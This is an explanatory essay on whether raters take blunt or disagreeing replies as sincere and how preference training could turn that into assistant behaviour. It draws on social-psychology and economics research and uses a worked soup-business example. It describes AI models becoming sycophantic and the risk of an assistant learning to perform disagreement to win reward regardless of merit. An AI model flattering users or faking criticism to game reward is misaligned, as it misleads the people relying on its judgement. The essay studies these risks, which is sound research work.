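# Do human raters read disagreeableness as sincerity, and what does that do to preference training?

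## What does the question mean, and how do raters' impressions reach a model?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behaviour through preference training. People called raters read two answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better. Developers collect thousands of these picks and adjust the model to give more answers like the ones raters chose.

A rater's pick reflects whatever swayed them, including things the developers never meant to reward. Rewarding flattery, the familiar case, can make a model more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with, flatters or validates a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. A less familiar worry is that raters may take bluntness or disagreement as a sign of honesty. Preference training could then teach an assistant to sound blunt or contrary even when it has nothing to object to.

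### Four replies to one business plan

Suppose a user asks an assistant to comment on a plan for a soup delivery business. Each order brings in $9, but the ingredients cost $5 and the courier costs $6, so the business loses $2 on every order. The plan is to fix this by selling more soup. Here are four possible replies.

| | Agrees with the plan | Criticises the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | "What a great idea! Your numbers look solid, and I think you're ready to launch." | "You've clearly put a lot of work into this. One thing needs fixing before you launch: you lose $2 on each order, so more orders mean bigger losses." |
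| **Curt** | "The numbers are fine. Launch it." | "This doesn't work. You lose $2 an order. Selling more makes it worse." |

A response disagrees when it contradicts or challenges a claim, in whatever tone, and it is disagreeable when its manner is blunt, cold, irritable or rude, whatever its content. The warm criticism disagrees without being disagreeable, and the curt agreement is a little disagreeable without disagreeing. Everyday talk of "brutal honesty" conflates the two. A rater who picks the curt criticism over the warm agreement may have liked the correct arithmetic, the lack of flattery, or both, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

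To separate the two effects, a researcher needs tone-matched pairs: two answers with the same content and different tone, or the same tone and different content. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports an experiment with roughly this layout. Its chatbot either did or did not adapt its stance to the user, and was either complimentary or neutral in manner. (Neutral is not rude, so the bottom row of the table goes further than that experiment did.)

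Curt replies are usually short, and raters tend to prefer long ones. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from visitors' votes, and found that longer and more heavily formatted answers tended to win. A curt reply may therefore lose votes for reasons other than its tone, so a careful test would compare replies of similar length.

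It also matters whether the plan deserves the criticism. At $15 an order the soup business would make $4 each time, and "This doesn't work" would be bad advice in any tone. Disagreement is warranted when a claim is false, unsupported or in need of qualification. It is performative when it makes the speaker look independent or honest but the claim gives no reason for it. We can't always tell which kind we're seeing from one reply, because an assistant that criticises every plan will be right about the $9 soup, but we can tell from how it responds to sound plans.

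### Whose plan is it?

The large preference datasets differ in whether the person rating a reply is the person whose plan it criticises. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model about anything they liked and choose between two replies at each turn. A crowdworker who proposed a bad idea therefore also judged the replies that criticised it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 OpenAI contractors rank answers mostly to other people's prompts, which came largely from OpenAI's customers. They warn that a contractor may misread what the customer wanted.

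An onlooker reads the curt criticism as addressed to someone else. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) deliberately used this arrangement in one experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Their crowdworkers compared replies to a user with a false belief that the crowdworkers didn't share, and the researchers expected this distance to make the judgements more reliable. That seems reasonable, but the votes don't show how the mistaken user would have chosen.

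The plan may also belong to somebody outside the conversation. A user who pastes in a business partner's plan, already suspecting that it is hopeless, may be delighted to see the assistant criticize it harshly. The assistant has then disagreed with the partner but agreed with the user who is rating it, so the user's admiration would be poor evidence that people reward an assistant for contradicting them.

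### Sincerity, honesty and preference

Perceived sincerity and perceived authenticity are both beliefs that an observer can get wrong. Perceived sincerity is the belief that a speaker means what they say, as when a user reads the curt criticism and thinks "at least it means it". Perceived authenticity is the related belief that a speaker's behaviour reflects their real attitudes and not outside pressure. A user might accept that the assistant means its criticism of the soup plan but attribute its cheerful manner to company policy.

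Actual honesty is much harder to measure. Ouyang and colleagues point out that measuring it would require comparing a model's answer with its "belief" about the right answer, which they had no way to inspect. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world were true. Raters comparing two replies can't inspect a model's beliefs either, so when asked to choose the more honest answer, they choose the one that seems more honest.

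Appearances can mislead the trained scoring model too. In one test, Bai and colleagues gave theirs two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The other was fluent, detailed and wrong in places, and the model scored it much higher. People had written both answers, which were probably unlike anything in the training data, so this was an extreme case.

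Competence and liking are also separate impressions. The user may find the curt critic expert and unpleasant, or charming and useless. Overall preference is the choice a rater makes after weighing all of these impressions, which needn't rise and fall together. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, the complimentary chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on social presence, the sense that somebody is really there (4.10 against 3.56), but whether the chatbot adapted its stance made no overall difference to how authentic people found it. A finding that angry speakers seem authentic therefore doesn't show that anyone believes them, likes them or would pick their answer.

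### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

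Next, the developers train a reward model on these comparisons. This is a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the rewards of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% if it is higher by 2. Training uses the raters' votes to infer the rewards. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, and training adjusts the model to minimise the total penalty.

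Suppose raters see 1,000 pairs of replies to plans like the soup business. Both replies in each pair point out the loss and differ only in tone, and raters pick the curt one 540 times. The penalty is smallest when the formula returns 0.54, which happens when the curt reply's reward exceeds the warm one's by ln(0.54/0.46), or about 0.16. This small majority is enough to make the reward model score curtness slightly above warmth. The formula also seems to describe real votes fairly well. Bai and colleagues compared the reward gaps in their helpfulness model with how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring answer, and the two matched closely.

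*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that paired comparisons can reveal differences in reward but not absolute levels, since adding 10 to every reward would leave every probability unchanged. If both answers in every pair were equally polite, the votes would therefore contain no information about the value of rudeness, and the reward model's score for a rude answer would be guesswork.

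In the last step, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtract a penalty when the assistant drifts too far from the model it started as. No rater needs to read these answers, because the reward model applies what it learned from the raters' votes to prompts they never saw. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the assistant directly on the raters' comparisons, so their choices still drive the result. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes this method as combining the reward-modelling and fine-tuning steps.

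In a commercial product, raters' impressions are one influence among several. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's training signals are meant to measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules, and whether users like them. The signal for whether users like an answer can come from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let people rate the answers they receive.

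### What raters are asked

Developers rarely ask raters which answer is more sincere. They ask which is better, and then say at varying length what "better" means.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full set of instructions for raters. The dataset, from the chipmaker Nvidia, holds over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. Raters should put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, and consider length and complexity of language only when everything else is tied. The list includes neither sincerity nor warmth. But one rule applies directly to the soup plan. When a question rests on a false premise, raters should generally prefer the answer that addresses the mistake. A rater who follows this rule will choose the critical replies over the agreeable ones without having to judge which are sincere.

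The raters also had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues searched these notes for keywords and found words about correctness in 49% of them and words about coherence in 50%. That fits the instructions, but it doesn't rule out that an impression of sincerity influenced the choices. The keyword list had no entry for honesty, and it counted "direct" as a word about coherence. People may also give a respectable reason for a choice they made on a feeling.

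Other instructions differ in how much they let tone count. Anthropic's early dataset is the one prominent case in which the question itself mentions honesty. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for the "more helpful and honest" reply and told them that lying isn't helpful. They did not expect much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often chose replies with broken web links. Raters who reward honesty without checking facts have to go by how an answer sounds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants only which answer they would prefer to receive, so any impression could affect their choice. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) instructed annotators to judge content rather than presentation. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) put correctness first and let politeness help break ties, which if anything would count against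 a curt reply.

Raters disagree even when they have instructions. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Bai and colleagues put agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers at about 63%. Individual raters are also inconsistent. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements three days later, they favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Such noise mostly cancels out if it favours neither side, but a reward model could learn a small, consistent preference for one tone from tens of thousands of comparisons.

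### Three links

Preference training can produce disagreement for show only if three things are true. First, raters must read disagreement or a harsh tone as sincerity and treat it as a trust signal, a feature of behaviour that people use to decide whether to believe a speaker. Second, that impression must make raters more likely to prefer the response. Third, training must be able to teach the assistant to sound critical without teaching it when criticism is due.

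The argument fails if any one link fails. Raters might see the curt reply as merely rude. They might find it sincere and still pick the warm criticism, which contains the same useful fact and is nicer to read. Or they might pick the curt criticism because it got the arithmetic right, and training would then reward correct arithmetic, which would be fine. We can't tell from votes alone which of these happened. Findeis and colleagues say that preference data "encourages" a trait when votes correlate with it, but they add that this establishes neither cause nor intent.

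The last link is the easiest to believe in general terms. An assistant has to work through the numbers to find the $2 loss, but it can write "This doesn't work" without doing so. If the reward model gives a little extra for that tone, the assistant can get it on every plan, good or bad. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that optimisation can magnify even small gaps in reward.

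Another case shows that a habit of style can spread in this way. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the company's models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to answers to the same problem that didn't. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet during training the mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate when it was off. However, OpenAI designed the reward to promote a playful manner, and does not trace the habit to raters' votes. Mentioning goblins is also much simpler to learn than a show of independence, which has to look like a judgement about what the user just said.

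## Why might disagreement or harshness be taken as a sign of sincerity?

There are some old and fairly good reasons why raters might see disagreement as a sign of sincerity. Most come from attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain one another's behaviour. Economists who study advice have reached similar conclusions through different reasoning. Two other ideas from psychology, naive realism and reactance, suggest that raters might not see disagreement this way.

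### Saying the unexpected

A dinner guest who praises the soup may just be polite, but one who calls it too salty almost certainly means it, because nobody says that out of politeness. In 1965, Edward Jones and Keith Davis theorised that we learn little about people from socially desirable acts, which almost anyone would perform, and more from undesirable ones, which have fewer possible motives. Under Harold Kelley's later discounting principle, the better the situation explains what someone did, the less we should conclude about the person. A company's wish to keep its customers happy would explain why its assistant praises a business plan, but not why it criticises one.

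In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) restated the theory to say that we should infer most about a speaker's real opinion when the opinion is unexpected and the speaker seems to have expressed it freely. In their second experiment, students read the draft of a college debate speech about Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true attitude, from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Some heard that the debater had chosen which side to argue, and others that the team's adviser had assigned it. Most of the students opposed Castro, so a speech in his favour was the unexpected one.

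| Average estimate of the writer's attitude | Debater chose the side | Adviser assigned the side |
|---|---|---|
| **Speech for Castro** | 57.67 | 41.33 |
| **Speech against Castro** | 22.89 | 23.74 |

Free choice changed the estimate by 16 points when the opinion was surprising and by less than one point when it wasn't. The theory predicts this pattern, but the first experiment didn't confirm it. The third, about racial segregation, confirmed it for a speaker from New Jersey but not for one from Georgia.

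Users learn little from an assistant's praise because they expect it, as the students expected the speech against Castro. Criticism is unexpected, like the speech in his favour, so users should take it as the assistant's real assessment if they think nobody told the assistant to criticise. But the students did not make enough allowance for assigned positions. They agreed that a debater assigned to defend Castro had very little choice, yet still rated him far more favourable to Castro than a debater assigned to attack him. A user who switches on a "blunt" setting might likewise feel that the bluntness is real, despite having asked for it.

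Half-hearted obedience also affected the students' estimates. They rated debaters who gave a balanced speech when ordered to attack Castro as more pro-Castro (around 40) than debaters who gave the same speech when ordered to defend him (33). Lukewarm praise from an assistant that usually gushes could similarly look like a concealed objection.

These experiments measured what students thought the speaker believed, which is close to perceived sincerity but not the same. Jones and Harris also expected a Southerner who chose to oppose segregation to seem more opposed to it than a Northerner who did the same, because they thought "mavericks" would seem especially committed. The students instead rated the Southerner as less opposed (80.80 against 90.06 on a scale from 15 to 105). Defying expectations therefore doesn't necessarily make a speaker's views seem stronger than those of someone expected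 to hold them.

People can be more convinced that a speaker is sincere and still like him less. Jones and Harris describe an earlier experiment by Steiner and Field in which an accomplice of the researchers argued for segregation in a group discussion. When he seemed to have chosen that role himself, the other members were more confident that he meant it, and they liked him less.

### Speaking against one's interest

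Whether a statement is unexpected depends on what the speaker stands to gain. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams proposed in 1966 that speakers are more convincing when they argue against their own interest, as when a criminal calls for tougher courts. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken separated two reasons for distrusting a speaker: knowledge bias, where the speaker's background may have distorted their picture of the facts, and reporting bias, where the speaker may know the facts but not want to tell this particular audience. A mayoral candidate who criticises a polluting factory to a business audience overcomes the suspicion of reporting bias, and so should seem sincere.

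An assistant's most obvious interest is in winning the user's approval. The critical replies to the soup plan risk that approval if the user wrote the plan, so they should seem sincere to that user. They shouldn't if the plan belongs to a business partner whom the user already thinks is hopeless, because the assistant can then criticise it without risking the user's approval.

In the 1980s, John Skowronski and Donal Carlston explained why bad behaviour affects impressions so strongly by how well an act distinguishes one kind of person from another. Dishonest people tell the truth much of the time, while honest people seldom lie, so we learn more from one lie than from one true statement. With ability, we learn more from a success than from a failure, because a strong chess player can lose a game but a weak one rarely beats a grandmaster. By this reasoning, a rude remark is good evidence that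 someone is unfriendly, but it is evidence of honesty only for people who already believe that honest people are ruder than liars.

### Suspicion of people who please

Harshness may also seem sincere by contrast with flattery. Vonk (1998), in *The slime effect*, found that people judged someone who was nice to superiors and nasty to subordinates to be extremely dislikeable and "slimy". Niceness to superiors was enough to make them suspect an ulterior motive, and nastiness to subordinates confirmed the suspicion. Ham and Vonk (2011), in *Impressions of impression management*, argue that people infer such motives spontaneously, for instance when they read that someone volunteered to help paint his boss's house.

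An assistant that depends on the user's approval is in a position rather like John's. The curt replies could seem more sincere than "What a great idea!" simply because they contain no flattery to arouse suspicion. But Vonk's experiments on the slime effect give a reason not to treat nastiness itself as a sign of honesty, since nasty behaviour in them made people think worse of the person's motives.

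According to Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, onlookers notice ingratiation quickly, while its targets are less suspicious and tend to like the person doing it. Flattery is pleasant, so the target has little reason to examine it. We should therefore expect a contractor who rates replies to a stranger's plan to be more suspicious of warm agreement than the user whose plan it is.

### What a Bayesian would conclude

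We can work out how much disagreement ought to change an observer's mind. Suppose advisers come in two kinds, sincere ones and flatterers, and a user starts out thinking that each is equally likely. Sincere advisers disagree with 40% of what users propose, and flatterers with 5%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that an adviser who disagrees is sincere:

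P(sincere, given disagreement) = (0.40 × 0.50) / (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 0.89

In a group of 1,000 sincere advisers and 1,000 flatterers, 400 sincere advisers and 50 flatterers would disagree. One disagreement therefore raises the probability that an adviser is sincere from 50% to 89% (400 of 450). The other 600 sincere advisers and 950 flatterers would agree, so one agreement lowers the probability from 50% to 39% (600 of 1,550). Agreement is weaker evidence because sincere advisers agree fairly often too.

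If each answer is independent of the others, five agreements in a row reduce the probability of sincerity to about 9%, and a single disagreement after that brings it back up to about 45%. Similarly, Willems writes in *I Trust LLMs More When They Tell Me I’m Wrong* that he trusted a model less with every turn in which it accepted his premises, and was relieved when it finally rejected one. He concluded only that the model could disagree with him, not that the rest of the conversation was right.

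So it's reasonable to take disagreement as a sign of sincerity, as long as flatterers rarely disagree. The result depends heavily on flatterers disagreeing only 5% of the time. If they disagreed 20% of the time, one disagreement would raise the probability of sincerity only to 67%, and if they learned to disagree 40% of the time, it would carry no information.

Flatterers are likely to agree when nobody can check the answer. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which a boss pays an employee to estimate some number. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's estimate only by how close it comes to the boss's own, so the employee has a reason to shade it towards what the boss already thinks. A rater who can't check an answer is in a similar position to the boss.

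The 40% is an average over good plans and bad ones. Suppose sincere advisers object to most bad plans but to only 5% of sound ones, the same rate as flatterers. Disagreement with a plan that the user knows to be sound is then no evidence of sincerity. A user who can do the soup arithmetic should count spotting the $2 loss as a sign of sincerity, but not "This doesn't work" when the soup sells for $15 and the plan is sound. Users who can't judge the plan have to rely on the average.

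The example also leaves out advisers who object to everything. Willems points out that a model told to find flaws will find them in strong and weak proposals alike, which makes its objections as hard to interpret as a flatterer's praise.

### When would rudeness be evidence?

The calculation so far doesn't include tone. Of the advisers who disagreed, 400 were sincere and 50 were flatterers. If half of each group disagreed rudely, the rude advisers would include 200 sincere ones and 25 flatterers. The probability that a rude adviser was sincere would still be 89%, so the user would learn nothing from the rudeness beyond what they had learned from the disagreement.

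Rudeness would be further evidence of sincerity if flatterers were less willing to be rude than sincere critics. If only 10 of the 50 flatterers were willing, 200 of the 210 rude critics, or 95%, would be sincere. The theory of costly signalling explains how such a difference could last. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 example, education can show employers that a worker is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that able workers find it easier to get.

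Suppose that a reputation for sincerity is worth $100 to an adviser, and that being rude costs a flatterer $150 in lost favours but costs a sincere adviser, who wasn't seeking favours, only $30. Sincere advisers then gain by being rude and flatterers lose, so rudeness is good evidence of sincerity. If rudeness cost both of them $30, flatterers would be rude too, and rudeness wouldn't distinguish them from sincere advisers. Rudeness is evidence of sincerity only if flatterers lose more by it than sincere advisers do, and its unpleasantness alone doesn't guarantee that.

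Harshness can be a sign of sincerity when the speaker could lose something by it, as a junior employee may by snapping at the chief executive. Chief executives usually face no such risk when they snap at junior employees. An assistant can write a curt sentence as easily as a kind one, and the main penalty for rudeness is whatever raters deduct for it. If raters began to reward rudeness as honest, they would remove the penalty that could have made it informative.

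### Advice as cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when it affects outcomes only by changing what the listener believes. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses a cheap-talk model that fits the soup plan well. In the model, an adviser receives imperfect information about which of two situations is true. A "good" adviser wants what the listener wants, while a "bad" one always pushes in the same direction.

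Suppose the bad adviser always wants the user to launch, perhaps for a commission. When the adviser has no future reputation to protect, a good adviser says honestly whether to launch, and a bad one always says "launch". Suppose also that plans are equally likely to be good or bad, that the adviser's information is right 90% of the time, and that the user thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad. By Morris's formula, the user should put the chance that the plan is good at 10% after "don't launch", and at only 63% after "launch". The user can trust the discouraging advice as much as the adviser's information, because only a good adviser would give it.

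But this credibility gives good advisers a reason to lie. Morris shows that if the adviser expects the user to come back, saying "don't launch" improves her reputation whether or not the advice turns out to be right. A good adviser who wants the user to listen next time may therefore advise against a plan that she thinks is fine. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice contains no information. In Morris's example, a well-meaning social scientist who isn't racist believes that affirmative action is bad policy, but recommends it anyway so that the policy maker won't think she is racist.

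People can fake offensive opinions to look honest, even though voicing them seems to damage the speaker's reputation. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) shows how this can happen by adding a a third round of advice and a third type of expert, who always tells the truth. A biased expert may then stop pushing his preferred view for a while to pass as the truthful type. When he does, an unbiased expert can sometimes show that she isn't the biased one by taking the "politically incorrect" position when she knows it to be false. The result holds only under particular conditions, and never with just two rounds, but it means that we can't treat a willingness to offend as proof of honesty when the speaker has a reputation to build.

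### Why critics may seem biased instead

All the theories so far assume a fairly detached observer who asks why the speaker would say such a thing. People whose own ideas are under attack may instead conclude that the critic is ignorant, unreasonable or biased. That conclusion would follow from naive realism, the tendency to think that we see the world as it is, so that reasonable people with the same information should agree with us. Pronin's *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* reviews evidence that people readily see bias in others, and even overestimate it, while missing their own.

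*When disagreement gets ugly* (2008) reports studies in which people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, which led them to respond with more hostility. Their hostility then made them seem more biased and less worthy of cooperation. If people react to assistants in the same way, we'd expect the person who wrote the soup plan to distrust both critical replies, especially the curt one. We'd expect the opposite if people took harshness as a sign of honesty.

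A user can think the assistant is biased, though, and still believe it means what it says. Naive realism therefore has less to do with whether the user believes the assistant is sincere than with whether seeming sincere helps the assistant.

Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance holds that when people feel someone is restricting their freedom to choose, they become motivated to restore it, often by resisting the advice or disliking whoever gave it. Forceful wording should provoke more reactance than a suggestion. The curt agreement, "Launch it", may provoke it because it is an order, although a user who was about to launch anyway may not mind.

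### Predictions for the four replies

The table applies each theory to a user who wrote the $9 soup plan, likes it and hasn't noticed the loss.

| | Warm agreement | Curt agreement | Warm criticism | Curt criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribution theory** | Says little about what the assistant thinks | Slightly more sincere, since it isn't flattering | Sincere | Sincere, and also unfriendly |
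| **Suspicion of ingratiation** | Most suspect, especially to onlookers | Less suspect | Slightly suspect, because of the opening compliment | Least suspect |
| **Costly signalling** | No evidence of sincerity | No evidence, unless curtness is costly | Sincere, if disagreeing costs approval | More sincere than warm criticism only if rudeness costs flatterers extra |
| **Naive realism** | Fair-minded | Fair-minded | Biased | More biased |
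| **Reactance** | Little resistance | Perhaps some, because it gives an order | Some resistance | Most resistance |

The two critical replies are the most useful comparison because both mention the same loss. If users find the curt one more sincere, they are judging sincerity partly by tone, probably because they suspect that warmth is meant to win them over. If they find both equally sincere but prefer the warm one, their trust comes from the content, and the rudeness only makes them like the reply less.

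## Do blunt, rude or angry speakers seem more sincere?

Researchers have tested this mostly with politicians rather than chatbots. In several experiments, offensive wording made a speaker seem more authentic, but "authentic" usually meant hard to influence. When one pair of researchers asked directly about sincerity, people rated a rude politician as less sincere than a polite one.

### Politically incorrect language

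*Tell It Like It Is* (Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino, 2020) reports a pilot study, six main experiments and three supplementary ones, with 4,956 participants in total. It defines politically correct language as language that seems sensitive to people's feelings, particularly those of disadvantaged groups.

Their second experiment is the cleanest, because it changed little more than the name of a group. In one version, a senator called for a national conversation about either "undocumented immigrants" or "illegals", without saying what the policy should be. The 305 participants then rated the senator from 1 to 7 on traits such as being strongly influenced by other people's opinions. The senator who said "illegals" seemed harder to influence and less warm, each by nearly half a standard deviation. The two senators seemed about equally competent.

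The table shows average ratings from this experiment and four others. Rosenblum and colleagues counted a lower score for being easily influenced as greater authenticity.

| Experiment | Participants | Easily influenced: correct wording | Easily influenced: incorrect wording | Warmth: correct wording | Warmth: incorrect wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Senator's remarks on immigrants or transgender people** | 415 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.33 | 3.74 |
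| **2. Only the group's name changes** | 305 | 4.46 | 3.77 | 4.31 | 3.60 |
| **3. Videos of real politicians** | 302 | 4.45 | 4.12 | 4.25 | 2.87 |
| **Online follow-up to 3** | 430 | 4.02 | 3.53 | 4.30 | 3.65 |
| **5. Opinions written by members of the public** | 358 | 3.83 | 3.43 | 4.66 | 3.53 |

The gain in authenticity is between about a quarter and a half of a standard deviation in each experiment. The loss of warmth is larger in most of them, and exceeds a full standard deviation in the third.

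The third experiment used clips of three Republicans. Jeb Bush, for instance, either spoke proudly of his bicultural family or complained about "anchor babies". The clips differed in opinion as well as wording, so this experiment separates the two less neatly than the second does. The difference in rated authenticity also narrowly missed statistical significance among the participants, who were mostly liberal students.

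In the online follow-up, some people read only a politician's biography. They rated him 4.17 for being easily influenced, about the same as people who had heard the politically correct clip. So the offensive clip made him seem more independent than the biography alone did, while the politically correct clip made little difference. That doesn't fit well with the idea that harsh speakers seem sincere only by contrast with people who are trying to please, although people may already assume that politicians are trying to please.

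### Authentic, or just stubborn?

Being hard to influence is only one part of authenticity, and a stubborn liar would score well on it. Rosenblum and colleagues chose it because people who listen to politicians often have to work out whether a stated belief is real or a response to outside pressure. That is reasonable to study, but it isn't the same as asking whether the speaker means what they say.

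The word "sincere" was on a different scale, the warmth score, along with good-natured, caring, tolerant and likable. That score fell when the language was offensive. It doesn't show how people rated sincerity alone, so they may have found the offensive senators sincere but unpleasant. But it gives no reason to think that offensive wording made anyone seem more sincere.

The first experiment also measured trust, on a scale that included whether the senator seemed honest. Conservatives trusted the politically incorrect senator 0.56 standard deviations more than the politically correct one, while liberals trusted him 0.25 standard deviations less.

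To provide material for the fifth experiment, 59 people wrote their true opinions on five topics, once in a politically correct way and once in a politically incorrect way. The writers felt more authentic when they were being politically correct (5.54 against 4.53 out of 7), but readers thought the offensive versions came from someone harder to influence. This shows that an audience can find a speaker more authentic when the speaker feels less so. It doesn't show that polite people are generally more genuine, because following an instruction to be insensitive may feel artificial.

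Most people don't seem to expect this effect. In a small pilot study, only 22 of 100 people predicted that politically correct language would make them seem less authentic. Preference training could teach a model to use the effect without anybody noticing, whereas a politician would have to notice it before setting out to exploit it.

The sixth experiment tested whether politically incorrect speakers seem more independent in real conversations. People who disagreed about federal funding for historically Black churches debated in pairs by text for 15 minutes, and the researchers told one person in each pair to use either politically correct or politically incorrect language. Partners of the politically correct debaters thought they had changed the other person's mind more than partners of the politically incorrect debaters did. But the politically correct debaters did not report being significantly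 more persuaded, so the difference in apparent independence may have been largely an illusion.

This last result needed a correction. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, and many of her co-authors have rechecked their work with her. Many Co-Authors' *Living #20* includes a statement by Schroeder, approved by Rosenblum, on their audit of this paper. Schroeder and Rosenblum found the raw data for every study and say that Gino neither collected nor analysed any of it. They also found that the paper misreported two averages in the fourth experiment, and that the sixth contained a mistake in matching people's answers with those of their chat partners. The journal had posted a correction by March 2024. They say that neither error changes the interpretation or statistical significance of any result.

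The paper stands, but some of its details need care. For example, the original text gives identical figures for conservatives and liberals in the first and second experiments, which can't be right. The overall effects are safer to rely on than the breakdowns by ideology in those two experiments.

### Who is insulted, and who is listening?

The fourth experiment varied the target of the insult. Its 801 participants read a senator's statement about one of six groups. Liberals sympathise more with three of the groups, such as undocumented immigrants, and conservatives sympathise more with the other three, such as poor white people in rural America. The offensive labels included "white trash" and "religious nutjobs". The table shows how much these labels changed the senator's ratings, in standard deviations.

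| | Liberal readers | Conservative readers |
|---|---|---|
| **Insult to a group liberals favour** | Authenticity +0.52, warmth −0.82 | Authenticity +0.62, warmth −1.03 |
| **Insult to a group conservatives favour** | Authenticity +0.62, warmth −0.40 | Authenticity +0.10, warmth −0.82 |

Conservatives found the senator barely more authentic when he insulted people they cared about. Rosenblum and colleagues conclude that sympathy for the target determines whether people notice the speaker's authenticity or his coldness. That explanation fits the bottom row well but the top row less well, because liberals also found the senator more authentic when he insulted groups they favoured, although the effect was too small to detect among the most liberal readers.

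The effect doesn't depend on politics. In a supplementary experiment, 402 people read a statement that called obese people either "obese individuals" or "fatties". Liberals and conservatives had similar sympathy for this group. Wording accounted for about 4% of the variation in perceived authenticity and 22% in warmth. If an assistant's rudeness works similarly, raters would mainly notice that the assistant was unpleasant.

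### Does agreement explain it?

People may call a speaker authentic because they agree with him. The fifth experiment in *Tell It Like It Is* tested this by comparing readers who shared the senator's position on immigration, abortion or transgender rights with readers who didn't. Those who agreed rated him 0.49 points harder to influence on the seven-point scale. Offensive wording raised the rating by 0.40 points, and this effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. Agreement therefore matters at least as much as wording, but it can't explain why the same opinion seems more independent when the speaker puts it offensively.

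Rosenblum and colleagues think the wording seems more authentic because it seems less calculated. They asked readers to rate each statement on nine qualities, including how offensive, emotional, scripted and strategic it was. Only the "strategic" rating helped explain the difference in authenticity. This supports the attribution theorists' idea that we discount what people say when they have something to gain by it.

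White and Crandall (2022), in *Perceived authenticity as a vicarious justification for prejudice*, give agreement a larger role. They propose that prejudiced people call other people's prejudiced remarks authentic to excuse them. Their measure is closer to sincerity than the one in *Tell It Like It Is*, because they asked whether a speaker was honest, genuine, authentic and true to themselves.

In their first study, 126 people read negative statements about Muslims, politicians, pizza, cookies and the beach. For each extra point of prejudice against Muslims, people rated the anti-Muslim statements 0.45 points more authentic on average. For politicians the increase was 0.16, just short of statistical significance. Prejudice against one group did not make attacks on the other seem more authentic, so these people weren't simply impressed by harsh talk. People who disliked pizza did not find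 an attack on pizza especially authentic, which suggests that agreeing with a statement isn't enough to make it seem authentic either.

The second study found the same pattern among people walking around the University of Kansas. Those who disliked illegal immigrants found hostile remarks about them more authentic, and those who disliked students at the rival Kansas State University felt the same about remarks such as the claim that its students "smell weird".

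White and Crandall then compared two explanations. One is that prejudiced people think their prejudice is common, so they assume that anyone who voices it really feels it. To test this, they told some of 211 participants that prejudice against transgender people was very common among users of the website where the study took place, and told the rest that it was very rare. The first group estimated that 55% of users were prejudiced and the second estimated 27%, but both found a hostile remark about equally authentic.

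The other explanation is that people call a remark authentic when they agree with it and feel they aren't allowed to say it. A study covering ten groups, from police officers to drug dealers, supported this. The link between prejudice and perceived authenticity was about twice as strong for prejudices that participants considered unacceptable (0.28) as for those they considered acceptable (0.15).

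Two final experiments varied whether blaming fat people seemed acceptable. Participants listed reasons why people might be fat. The researchers told half of them to write whatever came to mind and the other half not to blame fat people, because doing so was a sign of prejudice. Everyone then read answers that other people had supposedly given to the same question, including that fat people are "too lazy to exercise". In the first experiment, people with more prejudice against fat people found the insults more authentic only when they had been told not to blame fat people. The second experiment found a difference between the instructions in the same direction, but it was significant only when White and Crandall combined the data from both experiments.

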